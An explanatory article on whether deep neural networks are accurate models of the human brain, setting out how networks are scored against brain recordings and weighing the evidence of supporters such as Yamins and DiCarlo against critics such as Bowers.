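# Are AI Systems Accurate Models of the Human Brain, and When Does the Comparison Mislead AI Research?

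## What is being compared: artificial networks, brains and the meaning of "model"

Deep networks are computing systems made of many layers of simple units, joined by connections whose strengths change during training. Nearly all prominent AI systems are now deep networks, from programs that label photographs to chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their vocabulary comes from the study of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such cells could perform simple calculations. They were trying to explain the nervous system but, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), accidentally laid the foundation for artificial intelligence. Since the 2010s neuroscientists have also taken networks that engineers built for practical tasks and tested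 them as models of the brain. Neuroscientists disagree about how good those models are, and AI researchers disagree about whether to imitate the brain when they build new systems.

The word "model" has two uses here. In AI, a model is any trained network. A language model is a model of text in that it predicts which words come next. A model of the brain is a system whose workings can be used to predict or explain the brain's. A network can be an excellent model of text and a poor model of the brain, or the reverse.

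### Artificial networks

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols,

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant, the bias, that shifts the sum up or down. A common choice for f is the rectifier, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit has inputs 0.5, 1 and 0.2, weights 0.8, −0.3 and 1.5, and a bias of 0.1. The sum is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises to 3, the sum falls to −0.1 and the output is zero. Kell and McDermott, in *Deep neural network models of sensory systems*, call the resemblance to neurons and their connections a loose one.

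A layer is a set of units that work side by side, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a network that classifies images, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last outputs one number per category, which engineers interpret as a probability. The layers between compute increasingly complex features, because each builds on the layers before it. The bend in f is essential because if every unit returned only its sum, a hundred layers could compute no more than one layer could.

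Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect, and training sets the weights. Suppose the unit above should have returned 1 instead of 0.5. Its squared error is 0.25, and calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to each weight: −0.5, −1 and −0.2, with −1 for the bias. Moving each number by a tenth of its slope in the opposite direction changes the weights to 0.85, −0.2 and 1.52 and the bias to 0.2. The unit now returns about 0.73. Gradient descent repeats this step over a great many examples. A deep network also needs slopes for weights far from the output. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes them by working backwards from the error one layer at a time. Neuroscientists have usually considered this procedure implausible for a brain.

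A unit with a separate weight for each of an image's 40,000 pixels would have to learn what a cat's ear looks like separately at every position. A convolutional network avoids this by using small filters, for instance three pixels by three, and applying the same nine weights at every location. One layer may have dozens or hundreds of filters. Pooling then merges the responses of neighbouring units, often by keeping only the largest, so that exact position matters less. Part of this design came from research on the visual cortex.

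The transformer, the design behind today's language models, works on sequences. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every token's list with information from other tokens, a step called attention. For each token, the layer scores how relevant the others are and converts the scores into shares that add up to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It then blends information from the other tokens in those proportions. In "the dog slept because it was tired", the update of "it" can draw heavily on "dog". A further set of units then processes each token separately, and the two steps repeat in every layer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the main training task as predicting the next token from the ones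 before.

"Current AI" includes more than standalone vision networks and language models. Multimodal models handle text together with images or sound, and in agents, a model works through a long task by using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Comparisons with the brain have mostly used vision networks and language models, typically by presenting a picture or a sentence to a network and to a person or monkey. A result about sentences does not necessarily apply to an agent that spends a day rewriting a program, since much of what the agent does depends on software outside the network.

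### Neurons, the ventral stream and the language network

A neuron is a living cell that receives signals from other neurons at contact points called synapses, many of them on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. These signals change the cell's electric charge, and when the charge crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre to other neurons. An artificial unit outputs one number with no timing of its own, which researchers usually take to represent how often a neuron fires.

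The human brain's neuron and synapse counts are large and less certain than the usual figures suggest. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* gives 86 billion neurons with about 7,000 synapses each, or about 600 trillion synapses in total. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the data justify only a range of 61 to 99 billion neurons, which at 7,000 synapses each would mean about 430 to 690 trillion synapses. The brain's wiring also differs from the one-way chain of a simple image network. Some neurons excite their targets and others inhibit them, connections between brain areas mostly run in both directions, and a patch of cortex gets most of its input from other cortical cells and only a small part from the senses.

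The ventral stream is one of the two parts of the brain that matter most for the comparison. It is a series of visual areas, V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), that supports object recognition. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* summarises evidence that neurons in V1 respond to edges at a particular place and angle, neurons in V4 to the curvature of an object's outline, and regions of IT to more complex shapes. By the end of the series, the pattern of activity depends on what the object is much more than on its position, size or background. Humans and macaque monkeys can recognise objects in pictures that appear for less than a tenth of a second. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) calls this ability core object recognition and states that it is only one part of vision.

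The language network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, report that it responds to speech, writing and sign, during both comprehension and production, and that damage in adulthood to the left-hemisphere areas that house it causes language deficits. They distinguish it from the areas that process the sound of speech and from those that support reasoning. To find it in one person, researchers compare brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, used this test on 772 people and found 17 further areas that respond to both written and spoken language. The extended network still took up less than 5% of the brain's grey matter.

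Some neuroscientists reject this picture. In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) call the method circular because it defines a region by its response to language and then tests the same region for selectivity to language. They add that averaging over many kinds of linguistic material hides processing in other regions. Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko have an answer to the first complaint. They could pick out the network from brain activity alone, even in people who were resting or doing a puzzle, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Potential language-specific brain network identified*. The second complaint still stands, and it matters in practice because anyone who scores a language model against brain recordings must first decide which regions the model has to predict.

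### What electrodes and scanners record

An electrode is a fine wire in or on the brain. It can pick up the spikes of a single neuron next to its tip, the combined spiking of cells within 100 to 300 micrometres, or slower voltage changes that reflect activity up to a few millimetres away. Electrodes record timing precisely, but they cover little of the brain and sample its neurons unevenly. Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, points out that such recordings favour large, active neurons, which are a minority. Because the method is invasive, most spike recordings from the ventral stream come from monkeys.

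Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain without surgery. It measures the change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity, in small blocks of the brain called voxels. Wolna and colleagues' more recent scans used voxels two millimetres on a side and took one image every two seconds. *Of mice and men* gives a density of about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre for human temporal cortex, so a voxel of that size there holds about 200,000 neurons. In the sentence test, a new word appeared every 0.45 seconds, so each image spans more than four words.

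The fMRI signal is also indirect. In monkey experiments that Logothetis reviews, it tracked an area's input and internal processing better than the spikes the area sent out, and it sometimes stayed strong where spiking was absent. Attention can also change the signal. One set of human studies seemed to show that neurons in visual area V5 are tuned to the direction of motion, but the effect vanished when a later experiment kept attention equal across conditions. Recordings in monkeys had already established this tuning, so the conclusion was plausible, but the fMRI results were not evidence for it.

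*Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator* (Technical University of Munich, 2025) makes a more sweeping criticism of fMRI than the older cautions, but a less well-founded one. It claims that a stronger fMRI signal goes with reduced brain activity in about 40% of cases. That figure depends on estimates of oxygen use that vary widely from person to person. In the same data, about three quarters of the voxels show no statistically reliable change in oxygen use, and where the fMRI signal rose, clear contradictions between the signal and oxygen use were rare.

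### Four senses of "accurate model"

People who call a network an accurate model of the brain may mean any of four things.

| Sense | What has to match | Typical evidence | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Outputs for the same inputs, errors included | Choices and mistakes on matched tests | Computational, in part |
| Same internal representation | What the internal states encode, and which things they treat as alike | Predicting brain recordings from a network's activity | Algorithmic |
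| Same algorithm | The steps that turn one state into the next | Response times, interference with single steps | Algorithmic |
| Same physical mechanism | The parts and how they act on each other | Anatomy, cell physiology | Implementation |

The last column refers to the three levels of analysis that the computational neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes their physical form. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are entered in, and this follows from the rules of addition, regardless of how the machine works inside.

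Behaviour fits Marr's scheme imperfectly. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, equates Marr's top level with the mapping from inputs to outputs. But two systems that face the same problem can fall short of the ideal in different ways, and their mistakes are evidence of what each was built or trained to do. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. These errors fit a system trained to predict text.

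One calculator can model another in one sense of the word but not in a different sense. Suppose the first adds in columns, as children learn to. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to reach 85. The second starts at 47 and counts up by one, 38 times. Both give the same answer to every sum, so they are the same at Marr's computational level and comparing their answers cannot distinguish them. Their algorithms differ, however, and the difference shows in their timing. The counting calculator takes three steps for 47 + 3 and forty-seven for 3 + 47, while the column calculator takes two additions for either.

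Comparing the calculators' internal states could also mislead. Both hold the same two numbers at the start and the same total at the end, so an engineer who read the memory of one could predict much of what is in the other without knowing whether either one carries or counts. A shared algorithm also doesn't require shared parts, since the column method works in both brass gears and transistors. And a single chip can run both methods, so the same mechanism can carry out different algorithms.

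Kell and McDermott give two possible reasons why a network and a person might make similar mistakes. The network and the person may process the stimulus in similar ways, or any system that performs as well as a human may make roughly those mistakes. Kell and McDermott also regard deep networks as at best loosely analogous to neural circuits. This rules the networks out as circuit models but leaves open whether they describe what a brain area represents.

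It is hard to establish whether two systems share an algorithm, even when one is an artificial network and engineers can read every weight. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without further interpretation we can point only to lists of numbers inside a network and the arithmetic connecting them, which is like describing a calculator's procedure as a sequence of voltages. The word "algorithm" is also ambiguous, because some researchers have used it for the procedure that trains a network and others for what the trained network does. A network could come to recognise faces by the same procedure as an adult brain after training that no infant goes through, so evidence about how brains learn does not settle how they recognise faces.

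## The case that deep networks are the best models of the brain we have

Neuroscientists who defend deep networks as models of the brain mostly argue that they predict brain activity better than earlier models did. They add that a single network can take in a raw picture, recognise what is in it and, in the process, predict the activity of individual neurons. They accept that no present network works just as a brain does. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Martin Schrimpf have produced much of the evidence.

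Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) argue in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that a simulation of every molecule in the brain might explain thought no better than a second brain would. Labels such as "face neuron" are too coarse, because they leave out how the brain gets from patterns of light to a face. A deep network lies between these extremes. Researchers choose its architecture, its training data, its objective and the rule that adjusts its weights. Each choice corresponds to a question about the brain: how much wiring is there from the start, what experience adds, what a brain area is for, and how synapses change. Two networks that differ in only one of these choices are two hypotheses about the brain, and researchers can use brain recordings to judge between them.

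Doerig and colleagues borrow their standard of success from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. In Lakatos's account, a research programme has a core that nobody tests directly, surrounded by more specific hypotheses that can be tested. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. Similarly, if tiny changes to an image fool a network but not a person, Doerig and colleagues conclude that this network lacks some mechanism, and they keep the idea that networks are the right kind of model. No single failure can count against the core, but a long run without successful new predictions can, so the case for deep networks depends on the experimental record.

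### Scoring a network against a brain

The most common test uses an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from a network's internal activity. Researchers build and score one as follows.

1. They show an animal or a person a set of images and record how strongly each neuron responds to each image.
2. They run the same images through a trained network and save the activity of every unit in one layer.
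3. On part of the image set, they fit a regression that gives each unit a weight, so that the weighted sum of the units comes as close as possible to the neuron's response. The network itself does not change.
4. They use those weights to predict the neuron's responses to the images they held back.
5. They compute the share of the variance in the real responses that the predictions explain.
6. They divide that share by the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach on these recordings.

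Step 4 is essential because a layer often has more units than there are images. A regression with that many weights can fit almost any set of responses, including noise, so researchers can only tell whether the fit generalizes by testing it on new images.

The noise ceiling exists because a neuron does not respond identically each time the same picture appears. Suppose an encoding model explains 0.30 of the variance in a neuron's responses, and repeated showings indicate that the pictures account for 0.60 of the variance and the rest is noise. The ceiling is then 0.60, and the model scores 0.30 / 0.60 = 50% because it explains half of the variance that the pictures account for. If the ceiling were 0.30, the same predictions would score 100%. Some researchers report correlations instead of variance explained, which makes the numbers look larger, since a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to only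 0.25 of the variance.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare a network with the brain without the regression and without matching units to neurons. For every pair of images, researchers measure how far apart the brain's two patterns of activity are, then do the same for a layer of the network. Suppose the brain's patterns for a dog and a cat differ by 0.2, for a cat and a car by 0.8, and for a dog and a car by 0.9, while the network's differ by 3, 9 and 11. The scales differ, but the pairs come in the same order, so the rank correlation between the two lists is 1.

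Brain-Score, which Schrimpf, DiCarlo and colleagues launched in 2018, publicly ranks networks on such comparisons. Researchers submit a network, and the software runs it on fixed sets of images. It then fits regressions to recordings from the ventral stream, compares the network's choices with people's, and averages the results. Because every network is tested on the same data with the same procedure, anyone can check a claim that one is more brain-like than another. Critics dispute whether a high score reflects object recognition at all.

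### From hand-built models to trained ones

Before 2014, neuroscientists had good models of V1 but poor ones of V4 and IT. For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques viewed 5,760 images. Each image showed an object, such as a boat, a chair or a face, on an unrelated background, with its position, size and angle varied. The team also generated thousands of small convolutional networks and measured how well each one sorted the images into eight categories and how well it predicted the responses in IT.

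Networks that sorted images more accurately also predicted IT activity more accurately. The correlation between the two was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among those that a search procedure had selected for sorting accuracy. That search used no brain data, yet its best networks predicted IT activity as well as networks that the team had selected for predicting it.

Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network and tuned it on different objects and backgrounds. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below the top best matched V4, explaining 51.7%, compared with 34.1% for the best competing model. To test whether knowing what the objects are would be enough to predict IT as well as the network did, the team calculated how well perfect knowledge of every object's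 category would do. It did significantly worse than the network in IT and explained almost nothing in V4.

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) reached a similar result with RSA in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. They compared 37 model representations with fMRI data from people and cell recordings from monkeys, using about 96 pictures. IT separates animate from inanimate things and groups human faces with animal faces. Models trained without category labels reproduced neither pattern. These included a version of HMAX, which neuroscientists had designed to imitate the ventral stream. A deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs came closest to matching IT.

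Even so, no layer of that network reached the noise ceiling of the human data. To reach it, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had to add three new combinations of the network's units, fitted on separate pictures to distinguish animate from inanimate things, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. The representation that fully explained their data therefore included a correction they had chosen with IT in mind.

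*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) later measured how much such corrections contribute, comparing nine networks with fMRI data from 24 people who viewed 62 images. Training on object recognition raised the share of explainable variance that the networks explained by 57% over untrained versions of the same networks. Reweighting the features to fit the brain data improved the match by a further 124%. The networks seem to have learned many of the right features but in the wrong proportions. After both steps, all nine did equally well, although they ranged from 8 layers to 201. This suggests that the match depends on what they have in common, which is many layers of small local filters. It also means that this kind of test cannot identify which architecture is closest to the brain's.

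Researchers have since applied encoding models beyond vision. Schrimpf and colleagues extended them to language in 2021, and *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that alignment improves with model size.

### Using a network to control neurons

A network may predict a neuron's responses to photographs only because both track some third feature of those photographs. Such accidental success is less likely when researchers use the network to choose new stimuli and predict the response to each in advance. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes the procedure for images. Researchers first fit an encoding model to responses to natural pictures, then compute an artificial image that should excite a chosen target as much as possible. They show that image to the animal and compare the measured firing rate with the predicted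 one.

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo did this in 2019 with sites in area V4 of macaques. Their images, which looked like abstract textures, pushed the activity of the chosen sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They also tried to raise the activity of one site while holding its neighbours down, and partly succeeded, even where the neighbours responded to overlapping parts of the visual field. In MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, DiCarlo presented the result as a reply to people who doubt that such models bring understanding, saying the models are useful "whether you understand how the model works or not". His reply leaves open whether the models bring understanding, but the experiment shows that the encoding models contain information about V4 that nobody had been able to write down.

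Deep networks predict neural responses to some kinds of image much better than others. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) compared predictions of V4 responses to objects on natural backgrounds and to synthetic patterns generated by optimisation. With ResNet50, a widely used vision network, predictions for the object images correlated above 0.6 with the real responses at 85% of the recording sites. For the synthetic patterns, only 38% of sites passed that threshold, and at 40% the correlation fell below 0.4. When Ren and Bashivan instead used the synthetic patterns to fit the regression linking the network to the recordings, it predicted responses to those patterns better but hardly worked for the objects. Researchers can thus use an encoding model to find an image that strongly activates a neuron, even if the model poorly predicts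 how the neuron ranks other images of that kind.

Experiments on people must use weaker measurements. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes a system that combines an image generator with an encoding model of human vision to search for pictures that should produce a chosen pattern of fMRI activity.

In the best-known human experiment, *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people while they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They then used a regression on one layer of GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the average response of the brain's language network. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.56 for a perfect model. The predictions therefore explained about 46% of the variance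 that a perfect model could.

The team next ran about 1.8 million sentences through the encoding model and picked 250 predicted to excite the language network most and 250 predicted to excite it least. "Turin loves me not, nor will." was in the first group and "We were sitting on the couch." was in the second. Three new participants read both groups mixed in with the original sentences. Their language networks responded 85.7% more strongly to the first group than to the originals, and 97.5% less strongly to the second. The differences were smaller in four more people who read the sentences in blocks of one type, at 12.9% higher and 56.6% lower. The researchers also rewrote sentences step by step to push the predicted response up or down. The rewritten sentences raised the actual response but failed to lower it, probably because many had become something like word lists, which the encoding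 model had never been fitted to.

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen cited this experiment in an online exchange with the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had argued that correlations cannot show that a network works as a person does. Bowers agreed that it was a proper experiment but denied that it was a severe test, meaning one that a wrong model would be likely to fail. He wrote that complex sentences excite the language network and easy ones do not, and that many quite different models would predict this, as would many people without any model. Lampinen answers this line of criticism by saying that the language model both fitted the recordings and made new predictions that held up, which is what Bowers asks of a model in a particular domain. Lampinen also distrusts models that explain only a few simplified tasks, because many different mechanisms can solve a simple task and most could never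 handle the real task.

Tuckute and colleagues' data lend Bowers some support. Across the 1,000 ordinary sentences, a single number, the improbability GPT2-XL assigned to each sentence, correlated with the brain response at 0.30. The full encoding model's predictions also correlated at 0.30 with responses in new participants. The two correlations come from averages over different groups of people, so they are not strictly comparable. Human ratings of how grammatical each sentence was correlated with the brain response about as strongly. Much of the encoding model's predictive success may therefore come from tracking how odd a sentence is. The experiment is good evidence that researchers can use a language model to steer activity in the language network, but much weaker evidence that the model and the network process sentences in the same way.

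### Why optimising for a task might explain the brain

Supporters also claim that networks can explain why the brain is as it is. In an early version of this argument, Yamins and colleagues proposed that evolution and development had selected IT for success at recognising objects, and V4 for supplying what IT needs. If so, a network with a roughly brain-like architecture that engineers optimise for recognition should develop similar stages without being trained to match the brain. The V4 result fits this, because a middle layer came to resemble V4 even though the training objective applied only to the network's output.

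Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs developed this into a general method in 2023. People are much worse at recognising faces upside down, and the effect is smaller for most other objects. Researchers can train one network to identify faces and another to classify objects, then test both on upside-down pictures. Only the face-trained network shows the human pattern, which suggests that the effect comes from optimising for face recognition. Nobody can run this experiment on the evolution of a brain. But the networks show only that optimising for a task is enough to produce an effect, and the brain may have acquired it in another way. Critics have raised a related objection to network models of grid cells, neurons that help animals keep track of their position.

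The philosopher Rosa Cao and Yamins offer a reason to think the gap is small. An easy task has many solutions, so two systems that both solve it may have little in common. A harder task has fewer solutions, so if the task is hard enough and the systems are built along broadly similar lines, the few that succeed should resemble one another. This argument implies that researchers who want a brain-like network should make its task harder and more natural, and worry less about copying biological detail.

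In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola extended the idea from hard tasks to large datasets with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as saying that networks that learn from large and diverse data tend to converge on the same representations, because only one geometry is compatible with a dense enough sample of reality. Geometry here means which things a system treats as close together and which as far apart, which is what RSA measures. Huh and colleagues speculated that the brain's visual representations also converge on this geometry.

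Mineault points out that AI progress is not giving neuroscientists better models of the brain, which it would if the hypothesis held exactly for brains. Vision networks still account for only about half of the variance in IT neurons, roughly the level that Yamins and colleagues reported in 2014, and larger training sets do not appear to be closing the gap. Mineault treats convergence as the default and the remaining differences as what needs studying. Even partial convergence would help explain why nine very different networks did equally well in the study by Storrs and colleagues. It would also weaken the case for any single network as the right model, since almost any capable system should match the brain well.

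### Networks trained on brain recordings

The networks discussed so far learned to recognise objects or predict text, and researchers used brain data only to fit the final regression or reweight the features. Other researchers train large networks to predict brain activity directly. Good predictions from these networks do not support the argument from task optimisation, because the networks were trained to make them. These researchers want a stand-in for the brain on which they can run experiments quickly.

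One prominent example comes from MICrONS, a project that recorded activity in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and mapped its wiring. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from several mice watching videos. It predicted responses to new videos and to types of stimulus absent from its training, such as noise patterns and moving dots, and it needed little extra data to work for a new mouse. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* describes a more surprising result for models of this type. From a neuron's activity alone, researchers could predict fairly well which visual area it came from and distinguish as many as 11 types of excitatory cell.

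Experiments in mice have also tested such models in much the same way as the V4 experiment. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports on images that a model selected to differ from a neuron's favourite image but still excite the neuron strongly. As a control, the researchers altered the favourite image in random directions, by less than the model's selections differed from it. These altered images produced only 55% as much activity as the model's selections. The model had therefore distinguished the changes that matter to a neuron from those that do not, and closeness to the favourite image cannot explain the result.

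TRIBE v2, from Meta, predicts activity across the whole human brain at the much coarser scale of fMRI. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it feeds video, sound and a transcript into three existing AI models with fixed weights. A transformer then learns to convert those models' activity into a prediction for each second of scanning, at 20,484 points on the cortex and 8,802 voxels beneath it. The team trained TRIBE v2 on about 450 hours of recordings from 25 people and tested it on 695 others.

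For people who were not in its training data, TRIBE v2 predicted the group's average response better than most individual recordings did. In the dataset with the cleanest signal, its predictions correlated with the group average at nearly 0.4, about twice the figure for the median participant. This comparison favors the model somewhat, because each person's recording contains scanner noise and the predictions contain none. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16% of the variance. That figure is not corrected for noise, so it cannot be compared with the percentages for IT neurons. After further training on at most an hour of data from one person, the model predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model trained from scratch.

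d'Ascoli and colleagues also repeated classic experiments on the model instead of on people. When they fed it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, the predicted activity was highest in the regions that earlier scanning had linked to each. With language, it predicted a stronger leaning to the left hemisphere for sentences than for lists of words. These are known results, so they show that the model is reliable on familiar ground. A new finding that later held up in a scanner would be stronger evidence.

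TRIBE v2 is limited as a model of the brain because it treats the brain as a passive observer and inherits the slow timing of fMRI. To save memory, it also averages video features over each frame, which discards information about where things are and probably makes its predictions worse in early visual areas. *RABBiT* (2026) describes a model of responses to speech that outperformed TRIBE v2 even in visual regions when both received only audio.

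It is uncertain whether neuroscientists will learn anything from these models that they can put into words. The Transmitter cites a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers make a map as large as their empire, and nobody can learn anything from it. A network with enough parameters to reproduce a brain's activity could be as hard to understand as the brain, but it might still help doctors decide which neurons to stimulate in a patient.

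## The case that deep networks are not models of the brain

Critics of deep networks as brain models accept that the networks predict brain recordings, but deny that good predictions show a network recognises objects the way a brain does. Jeffrey Bowers, the psychologist who called the sentence experiment a weak test, made the fullest case with twelve colleagues in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). They concluded that existing networks were not good models of human object recognition, let alone the best ones.

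They start from the fact that a benchmark score is a correlation, and a system that works quite differently from a brain can still correlate with it. Scientists normally establish causes by changing one thing and seeing what happens. When psychologists changed images in this way, networks mostly did not respond as people do. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies from other researchers, including several who had built the field.

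### What a high score proves

One set of recordings in Brain-Score comes from two macaques that viewed objects in many sizes, positions and orientations. Brain-Score combines the results for all the images into one number, so the score cannot show whether a network and a monkey handle a change of size in the same way. Bowers and colleagues add that the recordings from IT came from only three monkeys, which saw two very similar sets of images.

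Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin point out that although a system that works like the brain would predict brain data, predicting brain data does not show that a system works like the brain. A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, even though the two share no mechanism.

A high score doesn't prove that a network is brain-like, but it can still be good evidence if unlike networks rarely score well. Suppose a brain-like network would get a high score 90% of the time. A high score then multiplies the odds that a network is brain-like by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 if only 10% of unlike networks would also get one, but by only 1.125 if 80% would. Nine very different networks predicted IT about equally well, and even untrained networks reportedly predict it fairly well, which suggests that the truth is closer to the second case.

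Marin Dujmović, Bowers and others tested the point with a network they had deliberately made unlike the brain. They added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, in a position that depended on the object's category, and the network learned to classify by the patch instead of the object. They then used RSA to compare the network with recordings from macaque IT. The network matched IT about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs when the distances between patches mirrored the distances between categories in IT, but less well when the patches were placed differently.

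The result shows that a good RSA score cannot rule out an accidental match. It does not show that ordinary networks get their scores by accident, because the experimenters had to know how IT arranges categories before they could place the patches. But ordinary photographs also contain confounds. An elephant's skin nearly always appears with an elephant's shape, so a network that relies on texture could predict neurons that respond to shape.

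In a commentary, Bradley Love and Robert Mok cited a study that goes beyond correlation. In that study, Nicholas Sexton and Love replaced the activity in one layer of a network with a transformed version of brain activity recorded for the same image, and the network still recognised objects more often than chance. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reply in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that the replacement cut accuracy from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in another. They add that the confound works in both directions, so if texture features can predict shape features, shape features can also stand in for texture.

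Both camps cite Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner's finding that networks whose activity varies along more independent dimensions predict visual cortex better, even after allowing for their size, depth and training. Bowers and colleagues take this to suggest that a network can score well just by giving the regression a richer set of predictors. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023), in *Going after the bigger picture*, answer that human vision is itself complex and that high capacity is "a feature, not a bug". The finding is compatible with both readings, so it does little to decide between them.

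### Severe tests

Bowers and colleagues take their standard of evidence from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Mayo (2026) explains that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of exposing the claim's flaws.

A severe test using simple line figures revealed a difference between how people and deep networks recognise shapes. John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz taught people to recognise figures made of joined lines, then showed them altered versions. In some, one line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. In others, two lines had moved, which changed more pixels but kept every such relation intact. People often mistook the second kind for the originals, but rarely the first. Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues found that networks mistook both kinds for the originals, even after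 explicit training on such relations. Photographs would not have revealed this difference, because the parts of a real object usually appear in their normal arrangement.

Bowers and colleagues list more than a dozen failures of this type. The best known is that networks often classify by texture where people use shape. They also acknowledge successes, such as a study in which, under some conditions, networks trained without labels showed the same illusions of gloss as people. The list covers networks from 2022 and earlier, many trained on about a million labelled photographs, so it cannot establish how later networks behave.

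Centaur, a newer example, is a language model that researchers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicted held-out data better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. In a comment under Mayo's post, Bowers reports that when he and others changed the tasks, Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly, while people manage about seven. He also reports that in a reaction-time task it would produce a response time of one millisecond, or any other time the researchers requested.

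*Nature*, which had published Centaur, declined to print the critique. According to Bowers, the editor wrote that Centaur's creators had acknowledged it was not a theory, and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. But remembering a list of digits is not an extreme situation for a model of human memory. And by giving the first reason, the editor largely conceded the critics' point that predicting 160 experiments did not make Centaur an explanation of how people think.

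Bowers also says that reviewers prefer papers reporting similarities, and that journals and conferences often reject papers reporting differences unless the researchers also offer a fix. If so, the published research makes networks look more brain-like than they are. His evidence is mostly his own correspondence with editors and reviewers, which shows that some of them hold this attitude but not how many. He sees some progress in a recent Brain-Score competition, which invited researchers to submit tests that networks would fail.

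### Is vision for naming things?

The argument from task optimisation relies both on benchmark scores and on the premise that evolution shaped the ventral stream for recognising objects. Bowers and colleagues doubt this premise. In their view, vision works out what is in the world, including the shapes of things and how their parts fit together, and people use this information to reach, navigate and reason as well as to name objects.

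They add that evolution rarely optimises for one goal from the start. The human spine is prone to injury because it evolved from one that suited four-legged animals. A capacity can also evolve without selection for it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved virtual robots, selecting some for how far they walked and others only for behaving differently from the rest. The robots selected for novelty walked further.

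These examples undermine the assumption that training on labels must lead to a human-like solution. They are weaker evidence against Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's version of the argument, which holds that harder and more natural tasks leave fewer possible solutions. Several commentators proposed moving toward such tasks, for example by training networks to use vision for action.

### Must a model of vision be able to see?

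James DiCarlo and six colleagues replied that Bowers and colleagues had criticised networks without offering anything better. They saw open comparison on shared tests as the only way to improve models of vision. Like several other commentators, they also required a serious model to take in real images. That requirement excludes most psychological models, which work on simplified drawings or exist only as verbal theories.

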